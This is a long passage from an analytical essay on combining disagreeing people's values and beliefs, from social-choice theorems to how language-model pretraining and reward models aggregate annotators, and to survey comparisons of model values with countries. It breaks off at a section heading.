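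Amartya Sen raised further objections to Harsanyi's theorem, summarised in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020). The theorem allows the weights to differ from one set of individual utilities to another, and utilities derived from choices between gambles describe people's attitudes to risk, which may not reflect how well off they are. The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin and others later partly answered these objections by finding versions of the theorem with fixed weights.

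*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that averaging probabilities also fails to preserve agreement about which facts are unrelated. Suppose a gloomy community thinks there is a 90% chance of a drought next summer and a 90% chance of an epidemic next winter, while a cheerful one puts both at 10%. Both are sure that the two events are unrelated, so they put the chance of both happening at 81% and 1%. The averages are 50% for the drought, 50% for the epidemic and 41% for both together. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%. Anyone who adopts the averages must raise the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 82% when a drought occurs, though both communities think a drought doesn't change the chance of an epidemic.

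A defender of averaging could say the drought is evidence that the gloomy community makes better forecasts. That is reasonable if the average represents uncertainty about whom to believe, but less so if it is meant as a shared view of the world. The independence would be preserved if we instead multiplied the communities' probabilities for each possible outcome, took the square root and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. But the collective probability of a statement can then depend on more than the probabilities people give to that statement.

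Average probabilities are also hard to act on, because an adult child can't be 40% obliged to accept a marriage. If the region accepts every statement with an average probability above 50%, it gets yes, yes and no, which is the doctrinal paradox again. To avoid this, the region could keep the probabilities and weigh them against what is at stake in each decision. But then it needs to average people's beliefs and their values together, which leads to another problem.

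Metschl illustrates it with two people, Alice and Bob, who must choose between two options with uncertain results. Suppose the options are farm plans whose results depend on whether the year is wet or dry.

| | Chance of a wet year | Plan X: wet / dry | Plan Y: wet / dry | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 10 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 70% | 2 / 9 | 9 / 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
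| Average of beliefs and values | 45% | 6 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer Y. But anyone who held their average beliefs and average values would choose X, and by a wide margin.

Mongin proved in 1995 that a better formula would not solve this problem. If people differ in both their beliefs and their values, any single set of probabilities and utilities that never goes against their unanimous preferences must copy either the probabilities or the utilities from one individual. Under a stricter unanimity requirement, even that isn't enough. Averaging Alice's and Bob's final verdicts would favour Y, by 5.95 to 4.25, and the region could follow the ranking this method gives across every possible choice. But by Mongin's theorem, no single set of beliefs and values can explain that whole ranking. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions (2025)* finds a related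 conflict among people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Under a variant of the unanimity requirement, the conflict arises even if they all have the same range.

Overriding a unanimous preference may be less objectionable than it sounds. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a unanimous preference has no authority when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. They all vote for the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

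Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler build on this idea. They require society to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities, and prove that society must then use weighted averages of people's utilities and probabilities. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for averaging beliefs and values. But it depends on ignoring some unanimous preferences, and Metschl points out that people might insist on their shared choice even after learning that their reasons conflict. If traditions support the same practice for incompatible reasons, as people on both sides of the bridge debate do, averaging their beliefs and values could eliminate that practice.

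Mongin also doubts that averaging probabilities is a good way to pool knowledge. Suppose 1% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew a white ball will say 1%, because the total is even only if the other ball was white too. If both say 1%, the average is also 1%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out from their answers that both balls were white, so the right answer is 100%. People from different traditions could be in a similar position if they have learned different things from their own histories. Combining what they know would then require asking how they came to believe it.

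### Ways out for majorities

Groups that need yes-or-no answers do reach consistent decisions, but only by giving up at least one of List and Pettit's conditions.

A common method is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. If the region votes on the duty of obedience and on the "if so" statement, it must conclude that adult children have to accept arranged marriages, which 60 of its 100 people deny. In the example with the three employees, the same method would impose a pay sacrifice that all of them oppose. People may also disagree about which statements are the premises. If the region votes on obedience and marriage first, it must reject the "if so" statement. If it votes on the "if so" statement and marriage first, it must reject obedience. These three results are the Hill, River and Coast value systems, so the person who sets the order of the votes can choose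 which tradition everyone will live by.

The region could also choose the consistent set of answers closest to what people said, which is the set that would require them to change the fewest answers in total.

| Consistent set of answers | Total changes needed |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes (Hill) | 120 |
| Yes, no, no (River) | 130 |
| No, yes, no (Coast) | 150 |
| No, yes, yes (nobody) | 170 |

The Hill people's values win, and again most of the region gets a marriage rule it rejects. This method gives no statement priority over the others, but the collective answer to one question now depends on people's answers to the other questions. List warns that this gives people a reason to lie. If the 25 Coast people pretended to share the River people's views, the River set would win because it would need only 80 changes. The Coast people would have to accept a duty of obedience, but they would avoid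 arranged marriages.

A third possibility is to accept only statements with very large majorities. List explains that if the largest group of statements that conflict only when taken all together has *k* members, accepting a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people support it always prevents contradictions. In the marriage example *k* is 3, so a statement needs more than two-thirds. Any three majorities of that size share at least one person, who believes all three statements, so the statements can't contradict each other if each person's beliefs are consistent. But a value system built this way is consistent because it leaves out the questions that people most need answered. The region would agree that elders are owed obedience and say nothing about marriage. On care for the old, *k* is 4 and the threshold is 75%. The region would agree unanimously that somebody must look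 after every old person who needs it, but would not settle whether any particular person has to do it.

Majorities also don't contradict themselves when people disagree along a single line. Suppose the three communities differ only over how much say parents should have in a marriage. Everyone thinks parents may give advice, Hill and River people think they may also forbid a match, and only Hill people think they may choose the spouse. The majority then holds that parents may advise and forbid but not choose, which is the River people's view. List (2002) proved a more general result in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. If an odd number of people can stand in a row so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, the majority's answers are those of the person in the middle.

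For such a population, the item-by-item majority is a value system that somebody already holds. But this solution gives up universal domain, because it works only if people's disagreements happen to fall along a single line. The three communities can't be ordered that way on the original statements about obedience and marriage. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring people closer to a single line, though they note doubts about this. A country whose politics runs from left to right may come close. The world's moral traditions probably don't, since even Schwartz's circle of ten values needs two dimensions.

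## Evidence from learning theory: how training combines people who disagree

A company that trains a language model on many communities' text and judgments has to combine them, even if nobody there thinks of this as voting. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective can act as a voting rule its designers never meant to choose. Of the two main stages of training, learning to predict text produces a mixture of communities, while learning from people's choices between answers produces a single ranking.

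### Predicting text

Suppose Hill people write 60% of a model's training text and River people write the other 40%. Whenever the subject comes up, Hill writers say that grown children must stay at home with their parents, and River writers say they don't have to. Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to the text that comes next. If the model can't tell who is writing, it does best by giving the Hill view 60% and the River view 40%. It should give a lukewarm view a probability near zero, because nobody expresses one.

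A text usually contains clues about which group its writer belongs to. Suppose 30% of River texts mention the care tax, but only 5% of Hill texts do. River texts that mention it make up 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of all texts, and Hill texts that mention it make up 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. A text that mentions the tax therefore has an 80% chance of being by a River writer, and an ideal model would assign the River view a probability of 80%. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength would raise this to 96%.

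Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, give the general formula. For each possible source, the ideal predictor multiplies the probability that this source is writing, given the text so far, by the probability that the source would continue with a particular word. It then adds up the results. This averages the sources' probabilities rather than their views, so two firm and opposite views stay firm and opposite.

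They also trained a model entirely on artificial languages, with a new one for every training text, so that it could predict well only by working out each language as it went along. They then tested it on Wikipedia text in six real languages. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per byte, and after a million bytes the model's loss was only 0.9 to 2.4. This is good evidence that models can infer a source from context, though moral traditions may be harder to tell apart than artificial languages.

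*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes language models as inferring a hidden concept from the prompt. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) argues that this is roughly right for features such as topic, where word order matters little. A writer's values are arguably a similar feature. But according to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model should reach ideal inference only with enough data, a flexible enough design and effective optimisation. A community that writes very little may not supply enough data.

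In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person at random and adopts their favourite option. In a pretrained model, people's chances of being picked depend on how much text they wrote, so a culture that wrote little would have little weight.

Within a single conversation, an ideal predictor would also give answers that fit the same community, because its earlier answers become part of the context. If one answer is that children must stay at home, the text is presumably a Hill text, so the predictor's later answers will oppose the care tax. A new conversation lacks that context, so the predictor may answer as a River person would.

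Developers can instead set a model to always give its most likely answer. Its answers then depend on whether the questions come in one conversation and in what order. The full region has 40 Hill, 35 River and 25 Coast people, who all write equally often. If people ask about the three duties in separate conversations, the model rejects all three, which is the item-by-item majority. If they ask in one conversation, starting with the duty of children, the model rejects that duty, which leaves only River and Coast people as possible writers. It then accepts the tax, because River people outnumber Coast people, and ends up with the complete River profile. If the conversation starts with the tax, the model ends up with the Hill profile.

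### How a reward model counts votes

The blending happens in the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, when a reward model turns the choices of many people, called annotators, into scores.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(someone chooses A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so it treats a Hill person and a River person who disagree as one person who sometimes wavers.

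In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, or how often people prefer each answer to the others. They assumed unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, nudging a score up or down can't improve the fit. For the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

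sum of predicted P(A beats C) = sum of actual shares preferring A to C, over all other answers C.

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. Suppose A had a higher Borda count than B but not a higher score. The formula would then predict that A does no better than B against any other answer and wins at most half its contests with B. A's predicted wins would therefore total no more than B's, even though A's actual wins total more than B's. This is impossible if each answer's predicted and actual totals are equal, so A must have the higher score.

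Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the result with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model gives red the highest score, although three of the five people rank blue first. The scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model therefore predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

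Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and 2,048 simulated choices. The trained model almost always output red when all three colours were available and blue when the choice was only between red and blue.

Red is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank blue last. A company might reasonably want its product to give answers that few people mind. But Borda count rewards lying. If blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 4 wins, green would rise to 5 and blue would win with 6.

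In the invented region, Borda count put tax-funded care first, family second and neighbours last, and so would a reward model trained on the region's choices. This ranking is transitive, but nobody in the three communities holds it.

It can also favour a compromise. Suppose annotators also see a fourth answer, which is to share care between families, tax-funded services and neighbours, and everyone ranks it just below their own community's arrangement. With 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, shared care wins with 200 points even though nobody ranks it first. Family and tax-funded care get 145 each, and neighbours get 110. This is probably the most direct way for training to produce the bland middle position that critics expect from averaging, but it happens only if the compromise is among the answers people compare.

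### Borda count and average benefit

Borda count can rank answers differently than their average benefit to people would. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, most of whom come from richer families. Those students slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students, while the poorer students badly need to hear about it. If mentioning the grant makes 80% of students worse off by 1 unit and 20% better off by 10, it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units. But Borda count gives the answer without the grant a higher score, because most students prefer it.

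No formula can recover the average benefit from people's choices alone. If half the people gain 3 units from an answer and half lose 1, the average is a gain of 1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. People make the same choices in both cases, with half favoring the answer and half opposing it. A reward model can still rank answers by average benefit under special conditions, for example if people's disagreements are equally large and follow the same pattern for every answer, but moral disagreements seem unlikely to be that uniform.

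Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of blending values in real data. They used a set of paired chatbot answers in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, so the two halves are rather like two communities with different values. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and the model trained on harmlessness alone did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both did so for 25.1%, which made it much less safe than the harmlessness model.

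How developers collect the choices may matter a great deal. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) cite a result by Xiao and others that this kind of training does follow majorities if only one person judges each pair. They also cite Hollender and Kraiczy's finding that giving some comparisons more weight can make a reward model respect majority preferences.

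### How common cycles are

No set of scores can match majority preferences that form a circle. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an option preferred by two-thirds of people must score about 0.69 higher than the other. The three leads would add up to about 2.08, but the differences between scores around a circle must add up to zero.

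Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no ties, a set of scores can rate the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when majority preferences contain no cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and if every way of dividing the population among those rankings is equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle.

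If at least three annotators rank the answers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. (Dong and colleagues attribute the increase in probability to adding annotators, but the theorem is about adding answers.) The simplest version of the theorem assumes that each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. A more general version allows some answers to be more popular than others, within fixed limits.

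These assumptions make cycles more likely than they would be among real annotators, who agree that a sensible answer beats gibberish and tend to rank answers like others in their community. Cycles were also rare in the real elections that voting theorists have studied. The theorem requires only one cycle among the 161,700 groups of three that 100 answers contain, and a cycle among three terrible answers would do no harm.

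More worryingly, under the same assumptions, the chance that any answer beats each of the others in a majority vote falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. A chatbot can answer a moral question in countless ways, so there may often be no answer that a majority prefers to every alternative.

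Dong and colleagues looked for the problem in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. Reward models compare numerical summaries of answers, and a crude summary can make two different answers look the same. More detailed summaries lost less information but revealed more preferences that no set of scores could fit. The models' total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so giving a reward model more detail about the answers can make public disagreement harder to fit.

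### Who pays for consistency

A reward model's ranking can't be circular, even when the public's is, but as a result it represents some people badly. In the region, 65 of 100 people prefer family care to tax-funded care. The reward model ranks tax-funded care higher and predicts that 52% of people would choose it.

Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. The best trade-off is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescale. Suppose the pretrained model recommends family care 40% of the time, tax-funded care 35% and neighbours 25%. With τ at 0.1, training changes these to about 36%, 62% and 2%. With τ at 0.02, tax-funded care gets 96%, even though it scores only 0.07 higher than family care. Liu and colleagues note that τ is typically small. A trained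 model can therefore still be a mixture, but it heavily favours the Borda winner.

Transitivity also applies only to answers to the same question. When a question has two possible answers, Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Suppose annotators from the region judge "yes" and "no" answers to the three statements about obedience and arranged marriage, each in a separate conversation. Without a penalty, the trained model would give the majority's answer to each statement, and those three answers contradict one another even though each ranking is transitive. Real training might avoid this if annotators see related questions together and mark down contradictions.

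### Other ways to combine people

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the standard method. The table compares two of them with a reward model that has no penalty, using the examples above.

| | Colours | Care for the old | Care for the old, with the shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | Blue 60%, red 40% | Family 40%, tax 35%, neighbours 25% | Family 40%, tax 35%, neighbours 25% |
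| Reward model | Red 100% | Tax 100% | Shared 100% |
| Maximal lottery | Blue 100% | Family 50%, neighbours 30%, tax 20% | Shared 100% |
| Population-proportional method | Blue 60%, red 40% | Family 40%, tax 35%, neighbours 25% | Shared 37.5%, family 25%, tax 21.9%, neighbours 15.6% |

A **maximal lottery** gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average in majority votes. If one answer beats all the others, it gets 100%. Otherwise several answers share the probability, which seems a fair reflection of a public with no settled preference. Adding an unpopular option like green doesn't change the winner. However, the probabilities don't match the population. River people make up 35% of the region, but their arrangement gets only 20%.

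**Nash learning from human feedback**, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, trains two models to compete at giving the answer people would prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution to this contest is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. When they trained Gemma with a related method, it almost always answered blue, with or without green. When three equal groups had circular preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on a single colour. But Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, Nash learning keeps several answers only when no answer beats all the others. On a yes-or-no question, it can therefore still exclude the answer that 49% of people prefer.

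A **population-proportional method** tries to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to do so, because populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. The comparisons do limit how many people can rank each answer first. If only 40% of people prefer family care to care by neighbours, then at most 40% can rank family care first. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer and scales the limits to add up to 100%. This gives the correct shares for the colours and for the region's three arrangements, but it gives shared care 37.5% even though nobody ranks it first.

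Proportional representation also conflicts with majority rule. When one answer beats all others, majority rule requires choosing it 100% of the time, so the answers other people prefer are never chosen. Kim and colleagues added a setting that trades one aim against the other and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, every film got at least 49% of its fair share, and people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time. With standard training and Nash learning, people preferred the choice about 78% of the time, but some films that people ranked first had no chance of being chosen. In a test on a language model with ten colours, even the most proportional setting gave the worst-represented colour only 9% of its fair share. A model that matched every share on each question separately could still combine answers that no community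 combines, as the region's answer sheets do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement. One cautious policy is to judge each answer by the low end of its range. In the test with harmful prompts, this policy cut the share of prompts on which the pooled model scored the harmful answer higher from 25.1% to 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

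### Averaging the models themselves

Developers can also average the models themselves. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and averaging the matching weights of two models with the same design produces a third model. *Personalized soups*, a 2023 paper by Jang and others that Kim and colleagues cite, proposes merging models this way to suit individual users. But averaged weights needn't produce averaged values, for the same reason that Cournot's averaged sides don't make a right triangle. Weights multiply one another inside a model. If one tiny model computes 3 × 1 and another computes 1 × 3, both give 3, but the averaged model computes 2 × 2 and gives 4. The error shrinks when the weights are close together, as they may be if both models are slightly adjusted copies of the same original. If the two models compute 2.1 × 1.9 and 1.9 ×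 2.1, both give 3.99 and the averaged model gives 4. Averaging the probabilities that two models give to each complete answer is more predictable, because it always produces a mixture.

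## Evidence from surveys: how close societies and language models lie to the average

A set of values that few individuals hold can still be close to the values of a whole society. Surveys suggest that most societies are close to the world average, at least when people rank broad priorities. Language models are harder to place. In a comparison of 106 models, most of those with published figures were further from the human average than any country is, but the comparison has serious flaws. Other researchers have placed models in the middle of the scale, near rich Western countries, or near the countries where their developers work.

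### National value rankings

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the priorities of people in 63 nations. Respondents rated values such as honesty and wealth as guiding principles in their own lives, from -1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers combined these ratings into scores for the ten Schwartz values, averaged the scores in each sample, and adjusted for some samples' tendency to rate everything highly. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 and students from 54.

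| Value | Teachers, 56 nations | Teachers, Singapore | Students, 54 nations | Students, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.68 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.45 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.41 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.25 | 4.71 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.17 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.41 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
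| Tradition | 3.02 | 3.58 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Stimulation | 2.92 | 2.78 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
| Power | 2.38 | 2.47 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

Benevolence came first and power last in all three sets of samples. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten value scores with the average of all the other samples in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Teachers in Brazil and students in Portugal, Slovenia and Norway reached 0.98, so their average priorities were almost the same as the average of the other samples. This is the best evidence that an average of many cultures' values can be close to the values of real communities.

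The main exceptions were in Africa. Correlations for students were only 0.57 in Uganda, 0.64 in Nigeria and 0.66 in Ghana, though those in Fiji (0.62) and the Philippines (0.69) were also low. All the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. African student samples had a mean correlation of 0.94 with the rest of their region, but only 0.73 with the world. The world average hides this second, fairly consistent ranking because only six of the 54 nations in the student set were African. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that conformity matters more in large households, and households in these countries averaged more than ten people. They also found signs that some respondents in Nigeria, Uganda and Fiji had trouble with the questionnaire, which probably explains part of the poor fit.

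High correlations with the average can hide large differences. Two nations that each correlate 0.90 with the same average might correlate only 0.62 with each other if they depart from it in opposite directions. Singaporean teachers and American students both correlated 0.89 with the worldwide average, but the Singaporeans ranked security first, and the Americans ranked hedonism third, compared with seventh worldwide. By Daniels's cut-off of 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, using the standard deviation between nations, the Singaporeans are average only on benevolence and power, and the Americans only on stimulation and tradition.

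Still, these gaps are small compared with the differences between values. The largest gap in the table is 0.7 points, for American students' hedonism, while benevolence and power differ by more than two points in the world average.

The ten values are also very abstract, which is probably more important. People who agree that benevolence matters more than power can disagree about almost any particular question, as Singaporeans and Andorrans do about homosexuality. So a society could recognise its own priorities in the world average and still reject many of the rules that came with it.

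### Differences within countries

National averages also hide disagreement within nations. In Schwartz and Bardi's samples, students rated stimulation 0.51 points higher than teachers did, while the standard deviation between nations on that value was only 0.41 for teachers and 0.34 for students. The two groups, often from the same countries, therefore differed more than a typical nation differs from the world average.

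Zhang and colleagues' study of 106 models provides a rougher comparison for all ten values together. The average distance between two survey respondents' sets of scores was 0.527. The two most different countries were only 0.484 apart, on a measure that counts differences in spread as well as in the mean. If a typical pair of countries is half that far apart, differences between countries explain at most about a fifth of the squared distance between two random people (0.242² / 0.527² = 0.21), and differences within countries explain the rest.

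This weakens the objection that a global average fits few people because people differ so much, since the average for Singapore or the United States has much the same problem. It also makes it more likely that the people closest to the world average are scattered across many countries rather than forming a community of their own.

### Where 106 models fell

Zhang and colleagues gave models 242 questions from the World Values Survey's seventh wave. They paired each question with 625 invented backgrounds that differed in things like economic hardship and the strength of social norms. They then turned the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values and measured how far each model's average was from the human average.

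| | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| Centre of the rarest human type | 0.691 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

The paper lists distances for 22 models. The 12 closed models average about 0.95 and the 10 open ones about 0.75. The paper puts the closed average at 0.984, apparently because it leaves out Claude Opus 4.6. A distance of 0.95, spread evenly over the ten values, is a gap of 0.3 on each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

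Zhang and colleagues conclude that most advanced models have a narrow set of values outside the range of human societies. Most of the closed models most resembled the rarest of the five human types, which the researchers call the "Dynamic Challenger". They suspect that training data and human feedback exaggerate whichever values people describe most favourably.

### A test for averages

If this conclusion is right, most models don't hold an average of the world's values. An average of societies must lie among them, because of the same convexity that made it safe to blend some of the model nerve cells. Any weighted average of national values is no further from a given country than the most distant other country is. No two countries are more than 0.484 apart, so every such average is within 0.484 of the human average, which is itself a weighted average of countries. Of the 22 listed models,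 only Hunyuan 7B is that close to the human average. Zhang and colleagues also report that most models are more than 0.484 from even the nearest country.

The test also works for mixtures. If a source answers as a Dane 80% of the time and as a Nigerian 20% of the time, its mean answers are a weighted average of the two countries' means. On these figures, 21 of the 22 models are therefore neither averages nor mixtures of countries.

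The models might still combine people unequally within countries, for instance by giving more weight to those who write a lot online. The rarest type's centre is 0.691 from the human average, further than any other type's, so no weighted average of the five types can be further away than that. Six of the 22 models are within this distance, including both Claude models. The other 16, including every GPT model, are further away.

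However, a profile outside the range of all societies could be an item-by-item majority. In the invented region, the scores in any weighted average of the three communities add up to 12, but the majority's scores add up to only 3, so the majority profile is outside the range. The same thing can happen with a real survey question. Suppose 60% of people in every country say that friends are "very important" and 40% say "rather important". Zhang and colleagues score these answers as 1 and 0.66, so every country averages about 0.86. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1, higher than any country, even though most people in every country give the same answer. A model that does this on many questions could end up well outside the human range even though each of its answers is common.

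### Problems with the comparison

The claim that models are outside the human range rests on distances between averages. Zhang and colleagues also argue that models have unusually narrow values, because 11 of 21 models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. But they compared each model's repeated answers with single answers from thousands of different people, and one person who filled in the questionnaire many times would also vary less than the people of a country.

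Their scoring makes the comparison even less informative. They averaged all the possible answers, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it, rather than scoring one answer at a time. A model that gave each answer as often as the world's population does would therefore score exactly the human average on every run. This means low variation doesn't distinguish such a mixture from a model with one fixed view, and only the position of the average can help.

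The paper's maps are also unreliable guides to distance. They reduce ten values to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar profiles together but which can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. The paper reports how far five GPT models are from the human average, both on the ten values and on the map. GPT-4o is the closest of the five on the ten values but the furthest on the map, while GPT-4o mini is the furthest on the ten values but the second closest on the map.

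A more serious problem is that the human averages look wrong. Universalism ranks first, power second and conformity third. Schwartz and Bardi found power last in every set of samples, and 20 years of social change are unlikely to have moved it to second. The scoring is a more likely explanation. The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure all ten Schwartz values, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to identify which values each question reflects. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Nearly everyone says friends matter, and a question with such high ratings raises the score of any value it counts towards. Schwartz and Bardi left friendship out of their scores because it doesn't mean the same thing in every culture.

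The distances between models and countries are still meaningful when values are mislabelled, because different scores on the same questions must come from different answers. But the mislabelling makes it hard to believe that models value excitement highly, as their high stimulation scores would suggest. Oddly, four of the five models that sorted the questions were also among those whose values the study measured.

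The comparison may also have treated people and models differently. In the paper's formula for models, some questions count against a value, while the formula for people has no negative weights. This may be only a difference in the write-up, but if the researchers used two methods, part of the gap comes from the difference in scoring. Models also had to answer against invented backgrounds, some of them stressful, while people answered as themselves. Those backgrounds could have shifted the models' averages.

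Finally, the rarest human type includes about a tenth of respondents, so the paper is wrong to describe it as outside the natural range of human values. The distances are good evidence that many models answer differently from the average person, but weaker evidence that no group of people answers as those models do.

### The middle of the scale

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The 24 questions came from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which places countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Whichever country the models imitated, their answers clustered near the middle of most dimensions, which the researchers call a "moderate cultural middle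 ground".

Their own figures suggest that this middle isn't the human average. For each country, they divided its distance from the average country by the models' error in imitating it. A model that gave the average country's answers every time, whichever country it was told to imitate, would have an error equal to that country's distance from the average. Its ratio would therefore be 1, as long as the researchers measured both distances in the same way. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries were below 1, and Bangladesh was lowest at 0.59. For those 15 countries, repeating the human average would have been more accurate than the models' imitations.

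The models' answers were therefore near the middle of the scale, which is not the same as the average of people's answers. On a question where most people in every country answer 8 or 9 out of 10, a model that answers 5 sounds moderate but is far from the average. Caution about controversial subjects could produce such answers without any averaging of cultures.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, collecting 332,640 answers. The models were fairly neutral on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. Overall, their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than asking in the local language did. Doing both worked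 no better than asking for that perspective in English.

A profile that is neutral on most questions and firmly liberal on a few might not match any country's. A model could end up with such a profile if it were trained to avoid taking sides except where its developers think one side is clearly right. Its values would then reflect a company's decisions about what is controversial, and surveys of the world's opinions would predict them poorly.

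### Closeness to the West

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Atari and others (2023) suggested in *Which Humans?* that language models share psychology's bias towards such populations. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this with World Values Survey questions on subjects such as stereotypes, trust and immigration. They compared the answers of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM) with each country's and checked whether the closest countries tended to be the most WEIRD. GPT-3.5 leaned most towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, a model built for many languages, leaned least.

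This method shows which countries a model is closest to, but not whether it is close to any of them. For example, Andorra's mean rating for homosexuality is 8.0. A model that always answered 10 would be closer to Andorra than to Singapore, but above both. A Western lean is therefore compatible with the large distances that Zhang and colleagues report.

Zhou and colleagues also found that BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less Western and more culturally varied, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The charters included regional ones from Asia, Africa and the Arab world, so the standards weren't only Western. Someone who wants a model to match the true world average would have to accept any prejudices common enough to affect it.

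### A preference for Nordic advice

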